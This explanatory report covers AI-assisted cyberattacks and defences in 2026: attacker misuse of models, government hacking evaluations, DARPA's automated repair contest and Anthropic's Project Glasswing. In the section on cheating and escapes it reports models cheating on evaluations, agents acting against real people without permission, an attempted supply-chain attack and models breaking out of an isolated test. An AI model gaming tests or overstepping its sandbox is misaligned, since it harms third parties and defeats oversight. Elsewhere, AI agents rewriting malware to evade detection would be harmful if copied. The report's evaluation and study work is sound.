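In spring 2026, a French-speaking activist working alone attacked European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and the software companies that serve them. Claude helped write and debug an exploit for an undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software. The exploit worked against at least four victims. At one company that runs a platform for political campaigns, the activist's AI agents took about 140,000 records, some of which showed people's political opinions. Anthropic argues that a year earlier a campaign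 like this would have needed many skilled operators.

That argument is plausible but hard to test, because nobody knows what the same person could have done without Claude. Another of Anthropic's examples is a Chinese-speaking group that searched for flaws around the clock. Two of its members were undergraduates, but they were studying computing, and one had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. Their being students therefore doesn't show that AI had turned beginners into experts.

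In a few cases, the attack itself depends on a model. PROMPTSPY, a malicious program for Android phones, sends a description of the phone's screen to one of Google's Gemini models and receives instructions on where to tap or swipe, so its makers do not have to program every step for every screen in advance. Google has disabled the accounts and other resources behind PROMPTSPY and found no app containing it on Google Play.

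AI's clearest effect may be to lower the cost of attacks, which makes targets such as a small clinic worth attacking. The victims would have little reason to care whether AI made the attack possible or only made it cheaper.

### Use by governments

Most of the public evidence about governments' offensive use of AI comes from company reports, which mainly describe China, Russia and North Korea. Google observed APT45, a North Korean group, sending thousands of repetitive prompts to analyze published flaws and check exploits for them. It also saw a group with suspected Chinese links use AI agents against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian security platform.

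The most detailed case since GTG-1002 appears in Anthropic's September 2026 report, which describes an operation whose methods and targets fit Russian state espionage. Other researchers have linked the operation to the group known as Midnight Blizzard. The group targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and was especially interested in military drones. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. When a security product recognized the group's malware, AI agents rewrote the code until the product no longer recognized it. Human programmers have always done this, but more slowly, and defenders counted on the delay.

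Much less is public about how the United States and its allies use AI in cyberattacks. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2023 required a five-year plan to bring AI into US Cyber Command's forces, and the command's budget request for fiscal 2026 included $5 million for a new AI project. Neither document shows whether the command has used a model in a live attack. The public record is therefore a poor guide to which countries use AI in attacks, since it depends largely on who publishes.

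### What the vendors' figures count

Google recorded at least 8 zero-day exploits a month in 2025 and 11 a month in 2026, with 22 in August, according to TechRadar. The count includes zero-days regardless of how attackers developed them, so it does not measure the effect of AI. Better detection would also raise the count.

In June 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. About 67 percent of them had used AI to make offensive tools such as malware, according to a summary by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). That figure is a share of banned accounts, not of attacks or attackers, since one person can open several accounts and a ban does not mean that a break-in occurred. People Anthropic failed to catch may also behave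 differently.

The same caution applies to the claim in Anthropic's September report that GTG-1002's way of working has spread to "every class of actors we investigated". The company chose the most notable cases from eight months and says they are not typical. They show that spies, criminals and a lone activist all work this way now, but not how common the practice is. Anthropic describes the "more than a dozen" zero-days that the Chinese-speaking group found in a single month as possible zero-days.

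Google's reports also cover more ordinary misuse of AI. Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote in February 2026 that attackers had used AI in late 2025 for "productivity gains" in research, deception and writing malware. In May, its analysts still found that attackers most often used models as other people do, to look things up and solve technical problems.

### What AI developers can see

A company that GTG-1002 broke into could have found signs in its own logs of an intruder using common tools, but it could not have seen the instructions to Claude or known about the other targets. A government might have learned some of this by intercepting communications, or by collecting reports from victims who had noticed something. Anthropic had the prompts, the results and the activity against all the targets, so it could tell what the operators wanted, how much work they left to Claude and where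 they stepped in. It could also stop them using its service without waiting for a victim to complain.

The Russian case shows how this view adds to older kinds of threat intelligence. In July 2026, Microsoft described how attackers were stealing hotel guests' data through the Wi-Fi. Two months later, Anthropic described the operation behind the thefts, including the agents that rewrote the malware. It also published indicators for this and several other cases. Its critics had asked for such indicators in 2025.

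Developers also have a limited view of attacks. Anthropic sees only what people do with Claude, and many attackers divide their work among several companies' models. Some use keys stolen from legitimate customers. A key is a code that gives a customer's programs access to a model. The French-speaking activist used only stolen keys for a month, which mixed the activist's traffic with that of the keys' owners. Google and CrowdStrike made several of their discoveries by finding servers that attackers had left open to the internet.

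A developer also decides for itself what to disclose and to whom. Anthropic sells Claude to defenders, and its report on GTG-1002 advised security teams to try AI, so the company had a commercial interest in how readers understood the case. It shared its indicators first with organizations it had agreements with. If attackers download an open-weight model, which its developer has released for anyone to run, and use it on their own machines, the developer cannot see their prompts or cut off their access.

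## Government tests of AI hacking and automatic repair

Known attacks show only what some people did with AI before someone noticed, so they are a poor guide to what a more careful attacker could do with a model, or to what the next model will be able to do. To find out, British and American government bodies have models attack computers set up for the purpose. An American research agency has also run a contest in which AI systems had to repair software.

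### Exercises and ranges

A capture-the-flag exercise hides a short piece of text, the flag, where the model should not be able to reach it. Suppose a tester installs the invented hospital program with its open administrator page and puts the flag in a file that only administrators can download. The model gets only the server's address. If it returns the flag, it has probably found the open page or another way in. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) uses such exercises to measure the separate technical skills an attack requires.

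A real intrusion combines many of those skills over hours or days. To measure whether a model can do that, testers use a cyber range, a simulated network where attacks can be run safely. UK AISI has most often used "The Last Ones", which simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, from exploring it to taking full control of it. The builders planted flaws that lead from each step to the next. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete all the steps.

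UK AISI usually limits how many tokens (words or pieces of words) a model may read and write in an attempt. The limit matters because newer models keep making progress when they get more tokens.

### The first completed network attack

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and at first gave it only to selected defenders. According to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model solved 73 percent of expert-level exercises, none of which any model had solved before April 2025. It was the first model to finish the 32-step test The Last Ones, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

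In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. The newer version's improvement over the earlier version, from 3 to 6, is weak evidence by itself, because with ten attempts each, two equally good models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. But the newer version also finished a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates a site with industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had never finished that range.

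Neither network had anyone defending it, so a model could set off alarms at every step without consequence. Suppose a defender had a 5 percent chance of noticing the intruder and throwing it out at each of the 32 steps. Only about 19 percent of attacks would get through all 32, and a model that finishes 6 of 10 attempts on the undefended range would finish about 1 in 10. The 5 percent is made up, and a model might behave more carefully if it had evidence that someone was watching. Still, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) recount in *Sovereign by necessity?* that Britain's NCSC had found in March 2026 that models' attacks tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect.

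UK AISI therefore claimed only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it had access. Many organizations have networks like that, and the forgotten server in the hypothetical medical practice also has no active defender.

### How fast the models are improving

UK AISI also tracks progress with a "time horizon". It estimates how long each exercise would take a human expert, then finds the exercise length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

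In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Starting from a 16-minute horizon, models would reach about 45 minutes a year later under the first estimate and about 94 minutes under the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* leaves open whether their results were the start of a faster trend or a one-time jump.

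The exercises had become too easy to settle the question. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even under a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Without the limit, the success rates are too high to calculate a time horizon. The human times are also uncertain, because UK AISI timed experts on a little over a third of the exercises and used expert estimates for the rest. But leaving out any single model moves the 4.7-month figure only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the figure does not depend on one unusual model.

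Two other groups have found similar rates. Software engineering results from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, imply a doubling every 4.2 months since late 2024. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, worked with ten security professionals and found that offensive cyber skills have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The growth rates can be compared with UK AISI's, but Lyptus's horizon of about three hours for Opus 4.6 can't, because Lyptus used a 50 percent success rate and UK AISI used 80 percent.

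### Turning a known flaw into an exploit

CAISI, the American counterpart, has used a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University called ExploitBench. It contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs embedded in web pages. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. The score is the share of 16 goals the model achieves, ranging from making V8 crash to running any code the attacker chooses.

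CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives these results, along with scores on CTF-Archive, a set of 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges:

| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 21.4% | 39.3% |

Mythos Preview has a clear lead on the first test. GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead on the second, but the difference could be due to chance. So the ranking of the top models depends on the task.

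ExploitBench tests a task similar to the one attackers gave exploit_agent, the system for turning patches into exploits that Google found in November 2026. The model doesn't have to discover the flaw, because the patch points to it. A high score therefore indicates a risk mainly to customers who install patches late, and gives little evidence of whether the model can find zero-days.

### How far open-weight models lag

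The delay before open-weight models catch up with closed ones gives defenders time to prepare, which matters because developers cannot cut off people who run open-weight models on their own machines. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, put this delay at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025.

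The range comes from two kinds of test. On short exercises, the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Opus 4.6 from February. On The Last Ones, it got only as far as Opus 4.5 from the previous November. Another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, was five months behind on the short exercises. On The Last Ones, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models at hacking even when it was new. Seven months is therefore probably too low an estimate of how far some open models lag on long attacks.

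Later that month the two institutes tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, before its weights were released. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed the attack on The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, just over three months after Mythos Preview first did so. But Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, about as far as Opus 4.6, which was five months older. It scored 32 percent on ExploitBench and never managed to run arbitrary code, the most serious outcome, which the best models achieved on about 20 of the 41 flaws. GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent in this test, slightly more than in CAISI's own report two weeks earlier, so gaps of two or three points between such reports mean little.

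A four-month delay is nearly three times the 43-day median that Verizon measured for fixing known exploited flaws. A reasonably diligent organization could fix its flaws in that time if its vendors found them early. Verizon's low figure for flaws fully fixed suggests that many organizations would not.

Open models also cost less. A full-length attempt at a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Nor did their safeguards stop them from attempting the tasks. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused to build an exploit in the ten ExploitBench tasks on which CAISI checked for refusals. The institutes tested the American models without some of their safeguards to measure their maximum capability, so the public versions would have done worse.

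### A hardened network

On September 1, 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach "Critical" in cybersecurity, the highest level in the company's safety framework. Under the 2025 version of that framework, a model can reach this level by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. The Last Ones could not test this ability because its targets were poorly protected and its builders had set up the attack route in advance.

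UK AISI spent five months building a harder range, "Zero Energy", with help from the NCSC and the security company SpecterOps. The range simulates a firm doing sensitive commercial research, with separate office, administrator and research networks. Internal traffic is encrypted or signed, administrators work from a dedicated machine, and software on the computers blocks suspicious programs. The goal was to recover the scrambled form of the password for the research network's main administrator account, and the builders planted no route to it.

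UK AISI published the results on December 1, 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* notes that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 of 11, with a twelfth run cut short by an infrastructure fault. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

The Astra models formed hypotheses about the protected services, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. UK AISI had not seen this behavior on its earlier ranges. Liu and colleagues tested models available up to January 2026 and found that the models often succeeded on the first try or not at all, because they failed to recover from their own errors. The tests differ, but the contrast is striking given the gap of less than a year.

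Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives a time of "just over five hours", which was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. At $168, an attack would cost less than the $500 in the invented small-clinic example, but a criminal would also have to get into the network first and get around the model's safeguards.

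A router setup mistake made the test easier than UK AISI had intended. It let the models pass off their connections as coming from inside the company, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. Real networks contain such mistakes too, but because of this one, the result provides almost no evidence about whether the models could get in from outside. The range also had no security team to respond to alarms. The goal was to recover a password, and UK AISI had switched off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords because it did not work well in the simulation. The patches on the machines dated from before September 2026.

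UK AISI nevertheless calls the findings a lower bound on the two models' abilities, since a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human partner could improve the results. That is a reasonable claim about skill, but the models' success rate against real companies could be lower than in the tests because defenders would catch some of the attacks.

The institute also considers the models' behavior on the range to support OpenAI's "Critical" rating, according to cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*. This outside assessment is useful because OpenAI had rated its own product. Woodward and Rogoyski had concluded from the attacks known earlier in 2026 that AI exploits existing weaknesses but does not yet create access where basic security is sound. Zero Energy is the best evidence so far against the second claim, although the faulty router makes it an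 imperfect counterexample.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization today, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he thinks the simulated network may be better protected than many real ones. He acknowledged that his advice, listed in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, contained nothing new. It includes dealing with flaws within hours rather than days.

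### Cheating and escapes during tests

In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all its cyber evaluations. A captured flag doesn't show how the model reached it, so evaluators have to read the record of the attempt to learn whether the model used the skill they wanted to measure.

Some models also acted outside their test environments. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents at UK AISI took sustained action against real people and organizations without permission. The institute later published an analysis of why one model, Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that others will install). OpenAI had a similar failure in July, when models in a supposedly isolated test reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the people who switched off the safeguards and did not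 isolate the test properly. UK AISI disconnected the internet when it ran Zero Energy.

### DARPA's repair contest

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military, ran its AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to August 2025. Teams built systems that had to find and repair flaws without human help. The systems worked on real open-source programs, written in C and Java, in which the organizers had planted realistic flaws.

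An invented flaw shows how such a system works. A program that opens medical scans reserves 64 characters of space for the patient's name. Each scan file states the name's length, and the program uses that number without checking it. If a file gives the length as 5,000 characters, the program writes far past the reserved space, which can let an attacker take control.

The system begins with fuzzing, an older technique that feeds a program huge numbers of altered files to find ones that crash it. Randomly altered files rarely get deep into a complicated program, because it rejects most damaged files immediately. A language model can read the code, find a length that the program never checks, and write a file that is valid except for that length.

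Next, the system confirms the flaw by running the program on the new file with extra checks switched on, which detect that the program wrote outside its reserved space. Anyone can then run the file to reproduce the error. This step filters out much of what made Claude's findings unreliable in the GTG-1002 campaign, since a crash that happens every time can't be a hallucination. The system also compares the crash with earlier ones to avoid reporting the same flaw more than once.

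Then a language model gets the code and the crash report and writes a patch, perhaps one that rejects any name longer than 64 characters. The system rebuilds the program and opens the malicious file again. If the program no longer crashes, the system runs the project's ordinary tests to check that normal scans still open. A patch that rejected every file would stop the crash but fail these tests. More fuzzing can expose a patch that is too narrow, such as one that blocks names of exactly 5,000 characters but allows names of 4,999.

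In the final, the seven systems together found 54 of the 70 flaws planted in 54 million lines of code (77 percent) and patched 43 (61 percent). A flaw counted as found if any one system found it. DARPA credited the winner, Atlantis, built by a group of universities and Samsung researchers, with finding 43 flaws and patching 31. Anyone using a single system should therefore expect lower figures than the combined ones. In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems together found 37 percent of the planted flaws and patched 25 percent.

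The average cost was about $152 per task, meaning per piece of code examined, not per flaw found or fixed. The systems took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and produced 11 patches for them. These are better evidence of practical use than the planted flaws, because the organizers could not have accidentally made them easier to find. But nobody knows how many other real flaws the systems missed, so their success rate on real flaws cannot be calculated.

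DARPA required the finalists to publish their systems as open source, and four did so when DARPA announced the winners. It offered another $1.4 million to teams that adapted their systems for software used in critical infrastructure. Trail of Bits, the security company that came second, released a version of its system that runs on a laptop. Attackers can also download these systems, and the parts that find and confirm flaws work just as well for them.

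### Repair outside the contest

Since then, the evidence on automatic patching has been thinner than the evidence on attacks. Google DeepMind said in October 2025 that its repair system CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months. People reviewed each patch before it was submitted. The figure shows that maintainers will accept such patches, but not how many the reviewers rejected or how long the reviews took.

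Liu and colleagues tested a method in which an attacking model and a defending model take turns on the same system. The defender learns from each successful attack what it has failed to fix. They report more successful repairs with this method than when the defender works alone. The method addresses patches that are too narrow, but it does less to stop a defender from breaking something irrelevant to the attack. The defending agents often did this in the contest Balassone and colleagues ran.

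A repair is harder to score than an attack. An attack has worked once the model has the administrator's password, but a patch may pass every available test and still break a scanner that nobody included in the tests. Mythos Preview solved 73 percent of expert exercises, and DARPA's finalists patched 61 percent of planted flaws. These results can't be compared to determine whether attackers or defenders are ahead, because the tasks and the criteria for success were different.

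The two kinds of test also leave out different parts of the problem. UK AISI's ranges had no active defenders, so they may overstate what a model would achieve against a company that watches for attacks. DARPA's contest ended when a system submitted its patch, so it measured how much defenders can find and fix, but not the exposure model's u, the share of machines that stay unpatched. Studies of real vendors have a similar gap. Mosk measures when a vendor fixes a flaw, but not whether or when customers install the fix.

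## Project Glasswing: early access for selected defenders

In the exposure model, defenders gained most when only they had a strong tool. Anthropic tried to create that situation in April 2026 by giving its newest model, Mythos Preview, only to selected organizations for defensive work. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish UK AISI's simulated network attack.

### The partners and the money

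Anthropic's April 7 announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), lists twelve launch partners: Anthropic itself, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave more than 40 other organizations, which it did not name, access to the model so they could search their own code and open-source code. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

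Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, which pay for running the model, and gave $4 million in cash to open-source security. The cash included $2.5 million, given through the Linux Foundation, for Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, two projects that help secure open-source software, and $1.5 million for the Apache Software Foundation. Participants who use up the credits pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

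The announcement describes a few flaws that the software's maintainers had already fixed. One was in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old and on a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw. For many unfixed flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash of the details, a short fingerprint that doesn't reveal them. Once the company publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that Anthropic had them in April, though a match doesn't show that the flaw is serious or even real.

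### Flaws found and flaws fixed

On May 22, a progress report also titled *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) gave the first results. The roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and most partners had found hundreds each. Cloudflare, which runs a large share of the internet's traffic infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

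Outsiders couldn't check the partners' total because most of the flaws were still secret. Anthropic gave more detail about its own search of more than 1,000 open-source projects.

| Stage, as of May 22, 2026 | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked, mostly by outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and as high or critical | 1,094 |
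| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

About 9 percent of the checked findings were false alarms, which is a low rate for automated searching. But the model also overrated the severity of many real flaws, and reviewers confirmed only 62 percent of the checked findings it had rated high or critical as belonging in those categories. Anthropic projects that nearly 3,900 of all 6,202 findings with those ratings will be confirmed. This assumes the 4,450 unchecked findings are as reliable as the checked ones, and the projection would be too high if reviewers started with the most promising.

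Only 14 percent of the reported flaws had a patch. Anthropic gives three reasons: most reports were still well within the usual 90 days, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and many maintainers were overloaded. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, uses figures for flaws of every severity. Of the 1,596 flaws reported to 281 projects, 97 were patched, or 6 percent. The Alliance also says that less than 1 percent of all discoveries were patched, but it calculates this by dividing patches in open-source projects by the partners' 10,000 flaws, which Anthropic counts separately.

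In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) was glad the flaws had been found but thought there was "something fishy" about data showing that almost none had been patched. The 90-day window probably explains some of this. He also complained that Anthropic asks for trust while withholding the details. That complaint is harder to answer, because outsiders cannot examine secret flaws and Anthropic alone decides when to describe its results.

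Schneier also denies that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models. The government tests don't clearly settle this. ExploitBench, where Mythos Preview had its clearest lead, measures exploitation, not discovery. Mozilla's tenfold increase is more relevant, although Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time.

### From invitation to application

IBM joined in May. On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organizations from more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got the model. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

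Anthropic also expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and thought that "hundreds of thousands" of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the best tools. About 200 organizations had access then, at most 0.1 percent of that number.

Anthropic next shared the model's results without giving direct access to the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, August 21, 2026) describes how enterprise customers can scan their code with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. The customer gets a list of flaws and suggested patches, and a person must approve each patch. The vendor of the invented hospital program could submit its code and learn that the administrator page lacks a login check, but could not ask the model to write an exploit for it. The public version of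 the model, Claude Fable 5, blocks security work that could help attackers as well as defenders. Anthropic also offered $35 million in credits to groups that help open-source projects.

This arrangement removes the most direct form of misuse, but a list of flaws is also useful to attackers. Customers are supposed to scan only code they own, but this is hard to verify for open-source code because anyone can copy it. Anthropic also relies on monitoring to detect abuse.

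On October 6, Anthropic reorganized its Cyber Verification Program into three tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.1, and moved the Glasswing members into the Specialized Access tier. Security teams can now apply for the tier that suits their work, so the invitation-only phase largely ended six months after the launch.

### How Mosk measured the effect

Anthropic itself chose the partners and reported on their progress. A November 2026 working paper by Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, uses public records to estimate the effects of early access. It covers CVE records and 720 flaws that appear only in China's national database. These records show whose product each flaw affected and when it became public, and other sources often name who found it. Two catalogs, kept by CISA and VulnCheck, list the flaws that attackers are known to have used.

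Mosk calls the twelve launch partners and IBM the "Glasswing firms". Disclosures were rising elsewhere too, so he could not simply count these firms' disclosures before and after April. He needed a comparison group of firms that certainly lacked the model. Other American companies are a poor choice because any of them could have been among the 40 unnamed organizations that joined in April or the 150 that joined in June. Chinese firms could not have joined, because Anthropic had barred companies under Chinese majority ownership from all its models since September 2025.

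Mosk's main comparison group is therefore 267 Chinese firms, including Huawei, Lenovo and several router makers. Their products are fairly similar to the Glasswing firms' products. Before the launch, memory errors, such as the unchecked name length in the medical-scan example, made up 41 percent of the Chinese firms' flaws and 33 percent of the Glasswing firms'. China regulates disclosure more tightly than the United States does, but Mosk found no sign that Chinese disclosure practice changed around April 2026.

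The method, called difference-in-differences, compares growth in the two groups from October 2025 to September 2026. Suppose a firm with access goes from 20 published flaws a month to 60, and a firm without it goes from 4 to 6. The first firm's count tripled and the second's grew by half, so the estimated effect is 3 divided by 1.5, a doubling. The groups may start at very different levels, as long as they would have grown at the same rate without the program.

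### More disclosures, from several kinds of finder

Relative to the Chinese firms, the Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by about 120 percent, or roughly 36 extra flaws per firm per month on a starting average of 29. High-impact flaws increased about two and a half times. Flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks, roughly doubled, so the increase went beyond the memory errors that AI finds most easily.

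The simple average rose even more, from 29 to 116 flaws a month, mainly because of Google and Microsoft. Google went from 70 flaws a month before the launch to 671 between June and September, and Microsoft from about 100 to 592. The Linux Foundation's count hardly changed, and JPMorganChase published no flaws. Mosk's main method weights every firm equally, so Google and Microsoft don't dominate the result.

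How much of the rise to credit to Mythos Preview depends on the comparison.

| Comparison | Estimated rise in disclosures |
|---|---|
| Chinese firms, through September 2026 | About 120% |
| Chinese firms, with the period since the release of Opus 4.6 separated out | About 63% |
| 26 large non-Chinese firms, through May 2026 | About 40% |

The middle figure adjusts for Opus 4.6, a public model that the Glasswing firms could use from February and the Chinese firms could not. The lowest figure comes from a comparison with firms such as Oracle, Intel and Fortinet, which could use the same public models. It is statistically weaker and covers only the first two months, before most of the surge. It may also be too low, because some of those firms may have had Mythos Preview already.

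The comparison group includes Cloudflare, although Anthropic's May update names it as a user of Mythos Preview. Cloudflare publishes so few flaws that including it can barely have affected the estimate. But counts of published flaws can miss much of what a company finds. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs with the model and published no CVEs in April or May. A company that fixes a fault on its own servers often has no reason to announce it, because customers don't have to install anything.

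People without access also contributed to the rise. The average Glasswing firm published about 4 flaws a month found by its own staff before the launch and 32 afterwards, which is strong evidence that the firms were discovering new flaws. But this increase in staff discoveries accounts for only about a third of the total rise. Flaws credited to individuals without a stated employer also tripled, from 11 to 33 a month, and Mosk says independent researchers had no access. Many of the outside finders were newcomers, who may have been using public AI models. The 120 percent figure therefore includes the effects of other changes that affected American products more than Chinese ones in 2026.

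A backlog of old reports doesn't explain the increase. The median time from reserving a CVE number to publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22. If the firms had been clearing a backlog, the median would have risen.

### Fixing times and the outside researchers

Mosk checked whether the extra discoveries slowed repairs. The Zero Day Initiative, a program that passes researchers' reports on to vendors, records when it reported each flaw and when the fix came out. Relative to other vendors, Glasswing vendors took no longer to fix flaws than before, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13 percent. Linux distributors such as Debian and Red Hat also kept up, releasing their own fixes a median of one day after publication.

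But both measures mostly cover flaws that have been fixed and published, so a backlog of unfixed ones would not show up in them. Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month, while the 13 firms' extra disclosures come to about 470 a month. At that rate, publishing the first month's finds would take about 21 months. The figures cover different organizations, and some bugs never need publishing, but the gap is large enough to suggest a backlog. Mosk himself thinks fixing flaws may be the next constraint.

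He also followed 7,237 outside researchers credited with a flaw in 2024. Vendors pay many of them through bug bounties, and the Glasswing firms' own teams were now searching the same code with a better tool. After the launch, researchers who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57 percent fewer flaws there than expected, judging by researchers without that specialty, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese vendors. They were no more likely to stop reporting altogether.

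The first effect is small in absolute terms, at about one fewer flaw every two years for each of the 981 people who had specialized in Glasswing code. Some of it may continue a decline that began in 2025. Outsiders as a group roughly tripled their reports to the Glasswing firms. The shift Mosk found was among the established specialists, and it happened while newcomers arrived in large numbers. It is still unknown whether the specialists earn less in bounties.

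### Whether attackers lost anything

Before the launch, attackers were known to have exploited 1.4 percent of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. That share then fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms. This drop could have happened without any change in attacks, so it may not be the success for defenders that it appears to be.

Suppose attackers exploit 14 of 1,000 published flaws, or 1.4 percent. If defenders then find and publish 1,500 more flaws that no attacker was using, the exploited share falls by 60 percent, to 0.56 percent, even though attackers still exploit the same 14 flaws.

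The same calculation can be applied to Mosk's figures. If the number of exploited flaws stays the same and disclosures rise by 120 percent, the share of disclosed flaws that are exploited falls by 55 percent. If disclosures quadruple, as the simple average did, the share falls by 75 percent. The measured fall lies between these two figures, so the added disclosures can account for all of it.

If early access had taken flaws away from attackers, the number exploited should have fallen. Mosk found no significant change. Both before and after the launch, the Glasswing firms published about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. For this count, he compared them with the 26 non-Chinese firms because attackers had exploited too few of the Chinese firms' flaws.

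The estimated change in the count is imprecise. For exploitation within three months, the 95 percent range runs from a fall of 68 percent to a rise of 38 percent. Within one month, it runs from a fall of 54 percent to a rise of 164 percent. Mosk's claim that the counts rule out a doubling of attacks therefore holds for the three-month figure but not the one-month figure. The fall in the share is also fragile. It is significant after one month only when compared with the Chinese firms, and after three months only when compared with the non-Chinese firms.

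Mosk concludes in his abstract that frontier AI "helped defenders find and fix more flaws before attackers exploited them". This fairly describes the added flaws, which attackers do not seem to have used, but it does not show that attackers would have found them later. Mosk is more careful in the body of the paper, where he attributes the lower share to dilution and calls the decline suggestive.

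He also explains why any preventive effect might take longer to appear. Attackers probably developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September before the launch. The Glasswing firms have only about four zero-days a month, so even a large drop would be hard to detect in six months. The zero-day share falls almost automatically when firms search their own code, because many zero-days are discovered only when someone notices an attack.

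The study is more useful for judging whether publishing so many flaws helps attackers. A widely used scoring system rated the new flaws about as likely to be exploited as the old ones. The number with publicly available exploit code rose by about two thirds, but known exploitation did not clearly increase. That is moderately reassuring, though the count covers only flaws published up to May. Attackers with a system like exploit_agent, which Google discovered in November, could make greater use of the next wave of flaws.

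Mosk's data do not cover whether patches were installed, and the exposure model shows roughly how much that matters. Suppose attackers find 20 percent of flaws throughout, while the share defenders find rises from 20 to 44 percent, an increase of 120 percent. If 30 percent of machines stay unpatched, exposure falls by a fifth, from 0.172 to 0.138. If 70 percent stay unpatched, it falls by only 8 percent, from 0.188 to 0.174, and Mosk's data could not distinguish this case from the first.

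### OpenAI's programs for vetted defenders

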